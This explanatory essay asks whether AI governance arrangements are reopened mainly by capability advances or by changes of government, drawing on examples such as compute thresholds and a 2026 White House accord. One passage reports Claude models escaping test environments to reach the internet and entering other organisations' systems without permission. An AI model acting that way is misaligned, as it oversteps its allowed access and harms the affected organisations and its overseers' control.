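# Whether AI governance settlements are reopened by advances in capability or by changes of government

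## What a settlement is and what it means to reopen one

Governments and technology companies govern artificial intelligence (AI) through statutes, executive orders, treaties, voluntary pledges and companies' own policies. The people who make these arrangements often present them as settling a question, and then they or their successors change them. One explanation is that AI systems become able to do things the makers had not planned for. Another is that an election brings to power people who never liked the arrangement. Courts, accidents, lobbyists and foreign rivals can also force a change. Several of these causes tend to occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one was responsible.

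On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short voluntary document on safety controls and audits. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* quotes the president calling the document "almost like a constitution, in a way". His AI adviser, David Sacks, treated the work as finished, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

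The text leans Amodei's way. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote a line in which the signatories allow that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. So on a single day the same document had makers who offered it as final and makers who offered it as provisional. (Constitutions, for what it's worth, come with procedures for amending them, so Trump's comparison may leave more room than he intended.)

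### Settlements and how hard they are to change

A *settlement* is a governance arrangement that its makers present as resolving a question, whether it is a law, an order, a treaty, a pledge or a company policy. It doesn't have to last, so an order that a new president revokes after a year was still a settlement. The accord is an awkward case because its makers disagreed, but it counts because the president of the United States put it forward as an answer. If Congress later wrote its four steps into law, though, nobody could fairly accuse the signatories of going back on it.

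How hard a settlement is to change depends a good deal on its form. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump "Undo"?* quotes 2016 guidance from the Congressional Research Service on what a new US president can reverse. A new president can revoke executive orders and withdraw agency guidance immediately, but must follow slow mandated procedures to repeal agency rules and cannot repeal a statute alone.

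| Form | Who can change it | What a change takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute | The legislature | A new statute |
| Agency rule | The agency | A set procedure, often a long one |
| Treaty | The states that joined it | Agreement among them to amend it; often one state can withdraw |
| Executive order | The president who signed it, or any later one | A signature |
| Company policy | Management or the board | An internal decision |
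| Voluntary pledge | Each signatory, for itself | An announcement, or simply stopping |

A policy can move between rows. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that Congress can write an executive order into statute, and can also cancel the legal effect of an order that rests on power Congress delegated. Even a policy in a form that is easy to change tends to persist, because leaving it in place takes no effort. Ben Wilhelm, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, quotes an adviser to President George W. Bush describing one order as something "future presidents have to repeal or live with".

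Pledges sit at the bottom of the table, and their reopenings are hard to count. In July 2023 seven companies gave the Biden administration a set of safety commitments. These were non-binding and applied only to future frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) that would surpass those already available, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) openly presents the companies' steps as interim, to be taken "now" while officials worked on regulation. A company that stops honouring such a pledge has nothing to repeal and may leave no record, so any list of reopenings probably misses some pledges that companies quietly dropped.

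Abandoning a pledge can have consequences, however. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, urges companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check them against what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The September accord has become a little harder to abandon, since the companies have now set dates for its steps while keeping them voluntary, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

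### What counts as reopening

A *reopening* is a formal decision to repeal, replace, amend, delay or renegotiate a settlement, or an official proposal to do so. Repeal is the easiest to spot. For example, the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration's AI strategy, cites the president's rescission of Executive Order 14110, his predecessor Joe Biden's main AI order. Delay is easier to miss because it changes only the date a duty starts, not its wording, but it can matter as much as repeal to a company that was about to comply.

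A bill or a government's draft amendment counts as reopening a settlement. Newspaper columns and campaign speeches do not count, and neither does drift, in which a rule stays the same while circumstances change. Legislators and ministries propose far more than they enact, so proposals and decisions need separate tallies.

Reopenings that follow a scheduled review should be distinguished from those that break a promise of finality. Suppose two legislatures each pass a law on AI in hiring, and each amends its law three years later. The first law had a review clause requiring officials to reconsider it after three years, while the sponsors of the second had promised employers that the matter was closed. Both amendments are reopenings, but they support different conclusions. The review clause explains the timing of the first amendment, and the law's makers kept their word by returning to the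 subject. Something must have led officials to break the promise in the second case, and it makes sense to look for that cause. Treating the two alike would make AI policy look less stable than it is and tempt people to look for a dramatic cause for an amendment that came from a scheduled review.

### Capability change and political turnover

*Capability change* is a change in what a technology can do, how cheaply it does it, or who can use it. Most public argument concerns what the newest models can do. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes the concern in Washington and Brussels over Mythos, a model Anthropic launched in April 2026. Changes in cost and access can also undo a settlement. A rule that relies on only five firms being able to afford a type of system may no longer work once five thousand can, even if the best system has not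 improved.

*Political turnover* is a change in the people or parties that hold the power to alter a settlement, so the same election can be turnover for one settlement and not for another. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, the Democrats won what WilmerHale says many have called a "blue tidal wave" at both federal and state level, and the firm expects more congressional oversight as a result. That is turnover for a federal statute. It is only indirectly turnover for an executive order, because Trump can still revoke or keep his own orders, although a different Congress may try to nullify them. It isn't turnover for a company's safety policy, where the equivalent would be a new chief executive or a new board.

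An official changing their mind does not count as turnover either. People often attribute a policy reversal to "the politics" without checking whether anyone left office.

### Causes that are neither

Several other things reopen settlements, and an analyst who files them under capability or turnover will get the wrong answer.

Courts are one. Judges may ask whether a president had the power to issue an order, whether Congress delegated as much as the president assumed, or whether the order violates a constitutional right such as free speech, as Richards explains. A ruling against the government can send officials back to the start with the technology unchanged and everybody still in their jobs. (Presidents do appoint federal judges, so some rulings are probably turnover arriving years late.)

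Lobbying is another cause, and it can overlap with turnover. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* reports that large technology companies launched a $100 million pro-AI super PAC, an American political committee that can spend without limit on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. If such money persuades sitting legislators to amend a law, the cause is lobbying. If it replaces them with legislators who amend it, turnover is the immediate cause and lobbying is the indirect one.

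Sometimes a settlement never takes hold. President Barack Obama ordered the Guantánamo Bay detention camp closed, and Wilhelm uses the episode to show that an order alone may not achieve its aim, even where a president has wide latitude. Officials who return to a rule because nobody managed to carry it out are responding to failed implementation.

New evidence about risk is easy to confuse with a change in capability. If testers discover that a model released last year can help someone plan a chemical attack, people know more about the model, but the model itself has not changed. The distinction is less clear if the testers got that result by inventing a new way of prompting the model, because the technology can then arguably do more than before.

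Rivalry between states can also reopen a settlement. In 2025 the White House agreed to let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Within weeks China had reversed course on buying them and the deal was in doubt, according to the same newsletter. Neither a better chip nor an election explains the reversal. Rivalry can also be a reason not to act. Trump told reporters on the day of the accord that he had not wanted to do much with China on AI "because we're leading", Rugaber and colleagues report. When a rival country catches up technically, however, that counts as a change in capability, because it changes who can use the technology.

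The last of these causes is incidents (accidents, attacks and other harmful events), and AI presents a hard case here. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that the administration's August 2026 talks with the companies followed a series of episodes in which advanced models seemed to go rogue. The accord asks companies to ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) links that wording to disclosures by three signatories, including four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

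Incidents and capability may both have brought the subject back. A leaky test environment is an ordinary engineering failure that could have happened with any model, but a weak model would probably have done nothing with its internet access. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, made roughly this connection when he told Rugaber and colleagues that the consequences of such events would grow "as the models get better".

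Two questions help to sort such cases. The first is whether an older system could have caused the same incident. If so, capability was not a cause. The second is whether officials were already moving to act before the incident. If they were, the incident may have sped up their action without being the reason for it. If only the newer system could have done the damage and no one in government had begun to act before it did, both causes were necessary, and the case should be recorded as "both". Crediting every such case to capability would decide the question in advance, since nearly any accident involving a modern AI system requires the system to be good at something.

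### Three claims of rising strength

People who say "AI will keep reopening these deals" may mean any of three things, each requiring quite different evidence.

The weakest claim is that AI settlements will be revisited. This is very likely true but not very informative, because legislatures eventually amend laws on most subjects, and every cause described above would lead to the same result. To be informative, the claim needs a time limit or a comparison with how often officials revisit settlements in other fields.

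A stronger claim is that capability change causes some reopenings without any turnover. One good case would establish this, provided the same people were in charge before and after. The obvious candidate is the order Trump signed on 2 June 2026, which set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. PPC Land describes it as reviving a safety review that Trump himself had abolished 17 months earlier. The presidency had not changed hands, so a change of president cannot explain the reversal. A month before the signing, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the administration recognised the models' "fast-growing capabilities". This does not prove that capability alone caused the reopening, because Axios also reported that the companies were cooperating to avoid harsher measures, which suggests that bargaining with industry shaped the result.

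The strongest claim is that capability change causes *more* reopenings than turnover does. No single case can support it. Supporting it takes a list of settlements compiled by someone who didn't know which had been reopened, a judgement about the cause of each reopening, and a rule for mixed cases. The result also depends heavily on which settlements are on the list. Turnover will look like a major cause if the list is mostly executive orders, which any new president can revoke with a signature, and a very minor one if it is mostly company policies, which face no elections. It is quite possible that capability dominates in one of these groups and turnover in the other, in which case an overall total would mostly reflect how many of each the researcher included.

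All three claims concern what reopens a settlement, not what officials then do with it. In a hypothetical country, the law requires a doctor to sign every X-ray report that software produces. Ten years later the software makes fewer mistakes than the doctors, hospitals complain about the wasted hours, and parliament takes up the law again. The party in office dislikes regulation and drops the signature requirement. The opposition would have kept it and added yearly tests of the software. Better software was the *trigger*, which put the settlement back on the agenda. The party in power determined the *direction*, meaning whether officials tighten, loosen or replace the settlement.

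The roles can also swap, so that a new government reopens the law because it had promised to review all medical rules, then loosens it because the software had become so good. In either case, someone who looks only at the final text of the law could easily name the wrong trigger. Evidence that one party always loosens such rules explains which way parliament changed the law, but not when it returned to the law or whether it would ever have done so.

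## The case that capability change reopens settlements

Anyone who writes a rule about a technology has to guess what it can do. The parliament that required a doctor's signature on every X-ray report assumed that software made more mistakes than doctors, and for some years it was right. People who think settlements are reopened mainly because capabilities change believe that most AI rules rest on similar assumptions, which sooner or later fail. When one fails, the rule has effects its makers never wanted, or no effect at all, and officials of any party have to revisit it. An election may decide what the replacement looks like, but on this view the old rule would have needed replacing anyway.

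### How the premises of a rule fail

Lyria Bennett Moses, a legal scholar at the University of New South Wales, noticed that lawyers in fields as different as railways and in vitro fertilisation (IVF) complain that the law has fallen behind. She also noticed that few of them had asked what their complaints have in common. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) she sorts the complaints into four problems. A new technology may need its own law. It may leave people unsure how an existing rule applies. An existing rule may cover conduct unrelated to its purpose, or fail to cover conduct within its purpose. And a rule may become obsolete because the facts that justified it have changed.

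A demand for a new law reopens a settlement only if officials had earlier decided not to regulate the technology. The other problems all concern existing rules.

Uncertainty about a rule often starts with one of its categories. Before IVF, the woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic mother, so a rule could award custody to "the mother" without defining the word. IVF made it possible for one woman to give birth to another's genetic child, and the rule no longer determined who got custody. The US federal courts had a similar problem. In the 1930s the drafters of their procedural rules listed what one side in a lawsuit could demand from the other, such as papers, letters and photographs. By 1970 computers were common enough that the rule-makers added computer data "to accord with changing technology". This is a clear example of capability change reopening a settlement, because the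 rule-makers gave technology as their reason and the issue seems unlikely to have decided an election.

Rules that miss their target can take much longer to fix. In 1842 a Massachusetts court held that a railway worker accepted the risks of the job, partly because workers seemed best placed to prevent accidents. Inventors then developed power brakes and automatic couplers, which made the companies better placed to prevent them. The companies were slow to buy this equipment, and in 1890 only 16,287 of 94,787 new freight cars had train brakes. Congress required the equipment in 1893, and employers who went without it could no longer argue that their workers had accepted the risk.

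Costs can change too. Some American states once let farmers claim for damage by roaming cattle only if they had put up a proper fence. Fencing was expensive, so the statutes kept the range open for drovers. Barbed wire made it cheap to fence large tracts, and the farmers who had lost in the legislature eventually won, as Bennett Moses recounts.

A single AI rule can depend on several such premises. Suppose a legislature requires a licence to train any model above a certain size. It is assuming that the model is the right thing to regulate, that size tracks danger, that training at this size costs too much for all but a few firms, and that a small team of inspectors can therefore visit them all. Any of these premises can fail on its own, and that gives someone an argument for reopening the law.

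The argument applies only to some law, however. In an earlier article, *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003), Bennett Moses points out that most new technology does not require the law to change, since killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly invented device. Dickinson (2026) argues that the general tools of the common law (law that judges develop case by case) govern new technology best, and that rules written for one technology are brittle. Dickinson offers this as a reason not to write such rules. But someone who believes that capability change reopens settlements can also use the point about brittleness, because many AI settlements are rules written for one technology.

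### Why better drafting does not solve it

Rules written in more general terms cover more inventions, but generality doesn't fully solve the problem. Bennett Moses illustrates this with car brakes. A law that requires anti-lock brakes is out of date as soon as someone invents a better brake. A law that requires cars to stop within a set distance still works for better brakes, but not for a car that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. A duty to act so as to preserve human life covers every invention, but a car maker couldn't work out from it what to build. So a rule precise enough to follow will contain some premise that a later invention can falsify, even if its drafters made no mistake.

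How often this happens depends on how fast the technology moves. Thierer (2018), in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, describes the *pacing problem* as the idea that innovation increasingly outruns laws and regulations. "There has always been a pacing problem," the Yale bioethicist Wendell Wallach says in an essay in The Bridge (2018), although he and others worry that the pace has picked up. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, apply the idea to AI and add that an AI system may have abilities that even its developers don't know about at first. A law could therefore rest on a false premise from the day it passes.

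David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related difficulty, now called the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Governments could easily control a technology while it is young, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing course is slow and expensive. The dilemma partly supports the capability view, because people who settle a question early do so when they know least, and later evidence will probably show that they got something wrong. It also poses a problem for that view, because if correction gets harder as the evidence comes in, officials may have excellent reasons to reopen a settlement but very little ability to do so.

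### A compute threshold, worked through

A *training-compute threshold* is a legal limit stated as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53, an AI safety law from 2025, sets the limit at 10^26 operations, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. The European Union's AI law uses 10^25. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, advice from the Institute for Law & AI to a California working group, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) explain that these thresholds are appealing because training compute is hard to disguise, a developer can usually tell whether its model is above the threshold, and more compute has generally meant a more capable model. But a fixed threshold also assumes that a given number of operations will keep producing the same capability, and that assumption is weak.

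Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly that premise decays. They first combined 1,324 test scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed a simple relationship:

capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The value of k averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's LLaMA models, chosen because models within a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply its operations by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. A developer can therefore reach last year's capability with about a sixth of the compute.

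A capability that takes 10^26 operations today will therefore take 10^26 ÷ 6^t operations after t years, or about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. A legislature worried about what models can do at 10^26 might set its limit ten times lower, at 10^25, to be safe. That margin would last about 15 months, the time it takes 6^t to reach 10.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from 1 to 50, which is wide mostly because the three LLaMA families imply different values of k. They are suspicious of the newest family, which gives about twentyfold on its own. If they track the models with the best algorithms at each date, whether or not those models were the most capable, the central estimate rises to ninefold. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses a lower rate, threefold a year. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic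 Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found slower progress in image classification, an older field. The compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the rate comes from | Time for 10^26 to become 10^25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Ho and colleagues, low end | Never |
| 1.7-fold | Hernandez and Brown | 53 months |
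| 3-fold | *International AI Safety Report* | 25 months |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 15 months |
| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | 13 months |
| 50-fold | Ho and colleagues, high end | 7 months |

The conclusion holds despite most of this uncertainty. A tenfold margin disappears in less than five years unless efficiency is barely improving, and in about one or two years at the rates researchers now use for language models. The rate could also rise as AI systems take over more of the research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, examines how far this is happening at one company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

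On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). So about a year after California adopted its limit, some of the most capable models in the world were under it. The disclosure doesn't confirm the calculated sixfold rate, because Kaplan did not track one fixed capability over time. Some of the 2026 Claude models may also have exceeded 10^26 operations. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), guesses that the very largest did.

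### What the sum leaves out

The calculation assumes that capability stays fixed while the compute needed to reach it falls. In practice, developers tend to use efficiency gains to build better models, and they also buy more compute. If their training runs grow fourfold each year, a company at 10^25 operations today will pass 10^26 in about 20 months, and a limit that once covered only a handful of leading models will cover many.

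Whether the limit is then too strict or too loose depends on what its makers wanted it to cover. It catches too many models if they wanted only the most advanced of the day, but misses more each year if they wanted any model that could help someone build a weapon. Weil and colleagues expect one error or the other by default, and consider it "entirely plausible" that a law will have both at once. Either error would be a reason to reopen the law, but the two would require opposite changes.

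The calculation also applies one rate at every scale, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. The rate near a legal limit could therefore differ from the average. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model. Weil and colleagues expect distillation to be one of the developments that bring dangerous models below a threshold.

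Falling training costs can also reopen a settlement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year, on top of a threefold gain from better algorithms. Together these make a given capability 3.9 times cheaper each year. At that pace, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost under $7 million in two years and about $110,000 in five. Inspectors enforcing a treaty would have to monitor ever more hardware to catch the same capability, and a treaty that assumed a few rich signatories could police themselves would be out of date.

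Capability can also grow after training has ended, without any change in the operation count. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, call such increases "non-model gains" and describe three main kinds. A user can let a model compute for longer on each problem. In one case they cite, a new method for this brought a small Qwen model level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. A user can also build a system around the model. Google's Big Sleep, for example, gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and found a previously unknown software flaw. Finally, an organisation can add something the developer never had, such as classified data. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, want rules about systems, companies and cloud providers to complement rules about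 models.

Changing the measure won't necessarily help. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories pace themselves with limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan replied that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. A limit based on loss alone would have treated them as nearly identical. Anthropic prefers a combination of measures that includes tests of what finished models can do. These tests are closer to what regulators worry about, although they too can miss what users later achieve with better tools.

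Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company called the 10^26 FLOPs training compute threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that it has recommended 10^25 since June 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains more efficiently. No election explains the change, but a company's recommendation is not an official proposal, so it doesn't count as a reopening.

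### From an outdated rule to a reopened one

The main weakness of the capability view is that officials often ignore good reasons to change an outdated rule. Bennett Moses claims only that her four problems are reasons why advocates "may urge legal change", and several of her examples show how little urging can achieve. From 1872, California law treated a husband who lived with his wife as the father of her children unless he was impotent. Courts had blood tests from the 1930s, but the state did not change the rule to allow for them until 1980. Capability change explains why that amendment made sense, but not why it came in 1980 rather than 1940.

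New technology can make a rule obsolete without causing it to be reopened. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was supposed to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which at the time meant digital tape. Winter and Bullock say the personal computer made the Act mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. But Bennett Moses saw no real reason to repeal it, since a rule about something people have stopped doing bothers nobody.

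Advice from the Institute for Law & AI also suggests that obsolete compute thresholds are not reliably reopened. Weil and colleagues write that any compute threshold "will inevitably become obsolete", and they worry that it will stay in place anyway. They complain that the final draft of SB 1047, an earlier California AI bill, had no way to update its definitions except for inflation, and they list several obstacles to updating: companies want predictable rules, legislators fear giving agencies too much power, and agencies may lack the expertise. They recommend scheduled reviews and a designated official to do the updating, which would be unnecessary if obsolete thresholds were reliably revised without them.

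So the argument must also show that when a premise fails, somebody with the power to reopen the settlement, or to put pressure on those who have it, gains a strong enough motive to do so. Raymond Vernon, a Harvard economist, described one way this can happen in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a study of multinational companies. A country that has copper but can't mine it offers a foreign company generous terms. The company builds a mine, which it can't move, and the government learns what the ore is worth and how to run the operation. The government then demands a larger share, and the company has little choice but to renegotiate. Vernon called the original deal an *obsolescing bargain*.

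In this account, terms are reopened because bargaining power has shifted and the side that gained it uses it to demand more. This can happen under the same government, whether or not anyone cares if the old terms were good policy. Much of the shift comes from sunk investment, though, so the account supports the capability view only where one side gained power by becoming able to do something new. In AI, power could shift toward a government that learns to test models itself, or toward the companies if government agencies come to depend on their models.

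The motive to reopen a rule is probably stronger when it catches too much than when it catches too little. Firms burdened by an overly broad rule know they are affected and have lawyers to contest it. Firms that escape a narrow rule usually have no reason to complain, and the people at risk may not know that they are. Anthropic's request for a lower limit is unusual for this reason. According to IT之家, McCandlish cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, that fell outside regulation because of reliance on the 10^26 limit alone. If capability change does reopen AI settlements, it should do so fastest where a rule burdens someone powerful, while a rule that has become too weak may stay in place until there is a public failure.

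## The case that political turnover reopens settlements

People who lose the fight over a settlement have a reason to reopen it from the day they lose, but they lack the power. On this view, a settlement lasts as long as the coalition that made it, or a later one that wants much the same thing, can defend it. When that coalition loses office, its opponents reopen whatever they can.

In 1994 US Republicans promised to cut government, and their targets included three scientific agencies in the Interior Department. The science had not changed much by 1995, but Republicans now had a majority in Congress. That year they abolished the Bureau of Mines and folded most of the National Biological Service into the Geological Survey, as Lewis recounts in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002).

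Unlike the capability view, this view also lets people predict roughly when a settlement will be in danger, because elections happen on known dates.

### Binding the next government

If elections threaten settlements, the people who make them should expect this and try to protect their work. Political scientists in the 1980s argued that such efforts explain much of how governments are organised.

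Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast set out one version of this case in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) and *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989). In their account, Congress passes a law on, for example, water pollution and leaves the details to an agency because legislators lack the time and expertise. The agency may later depart from what Congress and the president agreed. Correcting it with another law would require the House, the Senate and the president to agree again, and one of them probably prefers the agency's new position.

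Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 10. The House wants 3, the Senate 5 and the president 7, and they agree on 5. If the agency moves to 6.5, the president prefers the new position and can veto any attempt to go back. The agency is equally safe from reversal anywhere between 3 and 7, because any change would make one of the three worse off. So attempts to correct an agency afterwards often fail, even if nobody has left office.

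The coalition therefore acts in advance, writing procedures that decide who must hear about a planned rule, who may comment on it, how much evidence the agency needs and who can take it to court. These procedures give the groups that won the original fight early warning and a lasting advantage, so scholars call the technique *deck-stacking*. The agency keeps facing the pressures that produced the law, and it tends to keep serving those groups after their allies in Congress have left. A new majority that wants something else has to change the statute, which is much harder than pressuring officials.

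Terry Moe's *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) centres on the fear of losing office. Politicians hold public authority only temporarily, and their successors can lawfully dismantle everything they built. Those in power know they will eventually lose it, but not when or to whom, which Moe calls *political uncertainty*. They respond by writing detailed rules, setting up independent boards and limiting what officials may decide, which makes the agency harder for anyone to steer, including themselves. If they need their opponents' votes, the opponents will ask for features that make the agency slow or weak, so the two sides can together produce an agency that nobody would have designed for the job.

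Lewis treats Moe's account and that of McCubbins, Noll and Weingast as two versions of the same "hardwiring" argument. In Moe's account, politicians use their power to shut out their successors, while in the other they use structure to make a believable promise not to interfere later. Both assume that the structure will last.

Protecting an AI governance settlement against political turnover may leave it more exposed to advances in capability. According to Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' reading notes, Kathleen Bawn (1995) argued that a coalition can reduce its uncertainty about what an agency will do or about which regulation is best, but must trade one against the other. A legislature that ties an AI regulator to a precise list of tests, so that a hostile successor can't weaken them, also stops the regulator from replacing those tests when more capable models make them inadequate.

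It isn't clear that deck-stacking works very well, either. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined a reform of how Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, pays doctors. The agency asked for public comments, as the theory recommends, but then responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to the reform's intended beneficiaries.

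Politicians can also constrain their successors through the practical effects of their policies, though Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, complain that scholars have looked almost only at formal rules. Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, argue that presidents have less reason to revoke an order when revoking it would not undo its results. In their example, President Biden paused construction of Trump's wall on the Mexican border in 2021, but the barrier already built is still standing.

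All this effort to bind successors is evidence that politicians fear turnover. It is weaker evidence that turnover reopens many settlements, because if binding always worked, elections would change very little. The turnover view is right only if binding fails fairly often, which has to be checked by counting cases.

### How long policies last

Most political scientists who have studied whether laws and agencies end sooner under some governments than under others use *survival analysis*. This method estimates the chance that something will end in a given year if it has lasted until then. Medical researchers also use it to learn how long patients live and which treatments help.

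Lewis used the government's manual to follow 426 US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had ended by 1997. (He prints this as 62%, but it is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.) An earlier study by Herbert Kaufman counted only 27 terminations among 421 agencies, but his sample left out any agency created after 1923 and gone before 1973, which made agencies look durable.

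An agency was 67% more likely to end in a given year if the president came from a different party than the president at its creation. The rate was also about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress. A new House majority made little difference alone, but it mattered a lot as part of a complete change from one party controlling everything to the other. Lewis puts the increase in that case at 236%. He seems to have added separate percentages, but the effects multiply in this kind of model, so his printed coefficients imply an increase of nearly 400%.

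The study's weak point is its broad definition of termination. It counts the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress abolished in 1995, even though the commission's remaining functions went to a new board in the Department of Transportation. Lewis also counts an agency as terminated if its name, location and function changed, even if its staff and some of its work carried on. Some of these terminations may have left policy largely unchanged.

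Executive orders should show the effect of turnover more clearly, because they are easy to revoke. Thrower (2017), in *The Political Determinants of Executive Order Longevity*, applied survival analysis to orders revoked between 1937 and 2013, and found support for her theory that how long an order lasts depends on its own features and on later changes in the political climate. Lowande and Poznansky repeated her analysis and extended it to nearly 6,500 orders issued up to January 2021. They warn that the results of survival models of these data depend on how the researcher sets up the models, possibly because one order can revoke another.

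They preferred a simpler test of whether a president revoked the order during the next presidential term, which happened to 11% of orders. The chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher when the next president came from the opposing party, and about 3 points higher when one party had controlled both the presidency and Congress at the signing. Both effects are large relative to 11%. But the test doesn't count later revocations, and about three-quarters of the orders have never been revoked.

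Presidents can also reopen a settlement by amending or superseding an order rather than formally revoking it. According to *Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript on the same subject, presidents altered half of the executive orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, and some orders fell into more than one group. New presidents tend to begin revoking orders early. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, and Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009. Presidents altered fewer orders when they faced a hostile Congress or a disapproving public, so a new president may lack the power to reopen every settlement they dislike.

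Laws are harder to change, and the evidence about them is less clear. Jordan Ragusa used a legal database to track when Congress repealed any part of landmark US laws passed between 1951 and 2006, and he describes the results in LegBranch's *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* (2010). The repeal rate rises for about ten years after a law passes and then falls. It is 25% lower under divided government, and 20% lower if the party that passed the law still has a majority in at least one chamber.

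Ragusa counts a law as repealed once Congress repeals a single provision, which makes big laws look fragile. He applied his model to the 2010 health care law, which he guessed had 1,300 provisions. He put the chance of some repeal in the next Congress at 52% if Republicans won only the House that autumn, and in the Congress after that at 69% if they went on to win the whole government in 2012. Turnover raised the estimate, but more than half of the risk existed without a complete change of government, and Ragusa attributes most of the risk to the law's size. One provision likely to be repealed was a rule about tax forms that some Democrats already wanted to drop.

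In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found that significant laws made by diverse coalitions are less durable than those made by strong, unified ones, and that later political conditions, the courts and features of the law itself also affect the chance of amendment. Ragusa found nearly the opposite about a law's origins, with laws passed under divided government lasting longer when tracked for long enough. Both findings could be right, because a clumsy compromise may need many amendments but have too much support in both parties to be repealed. But an amendment that repairs a compromise is not obviously retaliation by the losing side, so a study that counts all amendments will overstate how often turnover is responsible.

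William Howell, Christopher Berry and Barry Burden (2010) applied the same approach to federal programmes, explaining how long they survive by the politics at their creation and afterwards. Lowande and Poznansky criticise them for taking as given how hard a policy is to change, although its makers can deliberately make it harder.

The longest record fits the turnover view best. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) studied repeals by Congress from 1877 to 2012. The repeals came in bursts, and LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) reports that they tended to occur when the majority party was ideologically united and had returned to power after a long time in the minority. We would expect this pattern if losing parties store up grievances and act on them when they can.

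### The Mexico City policy

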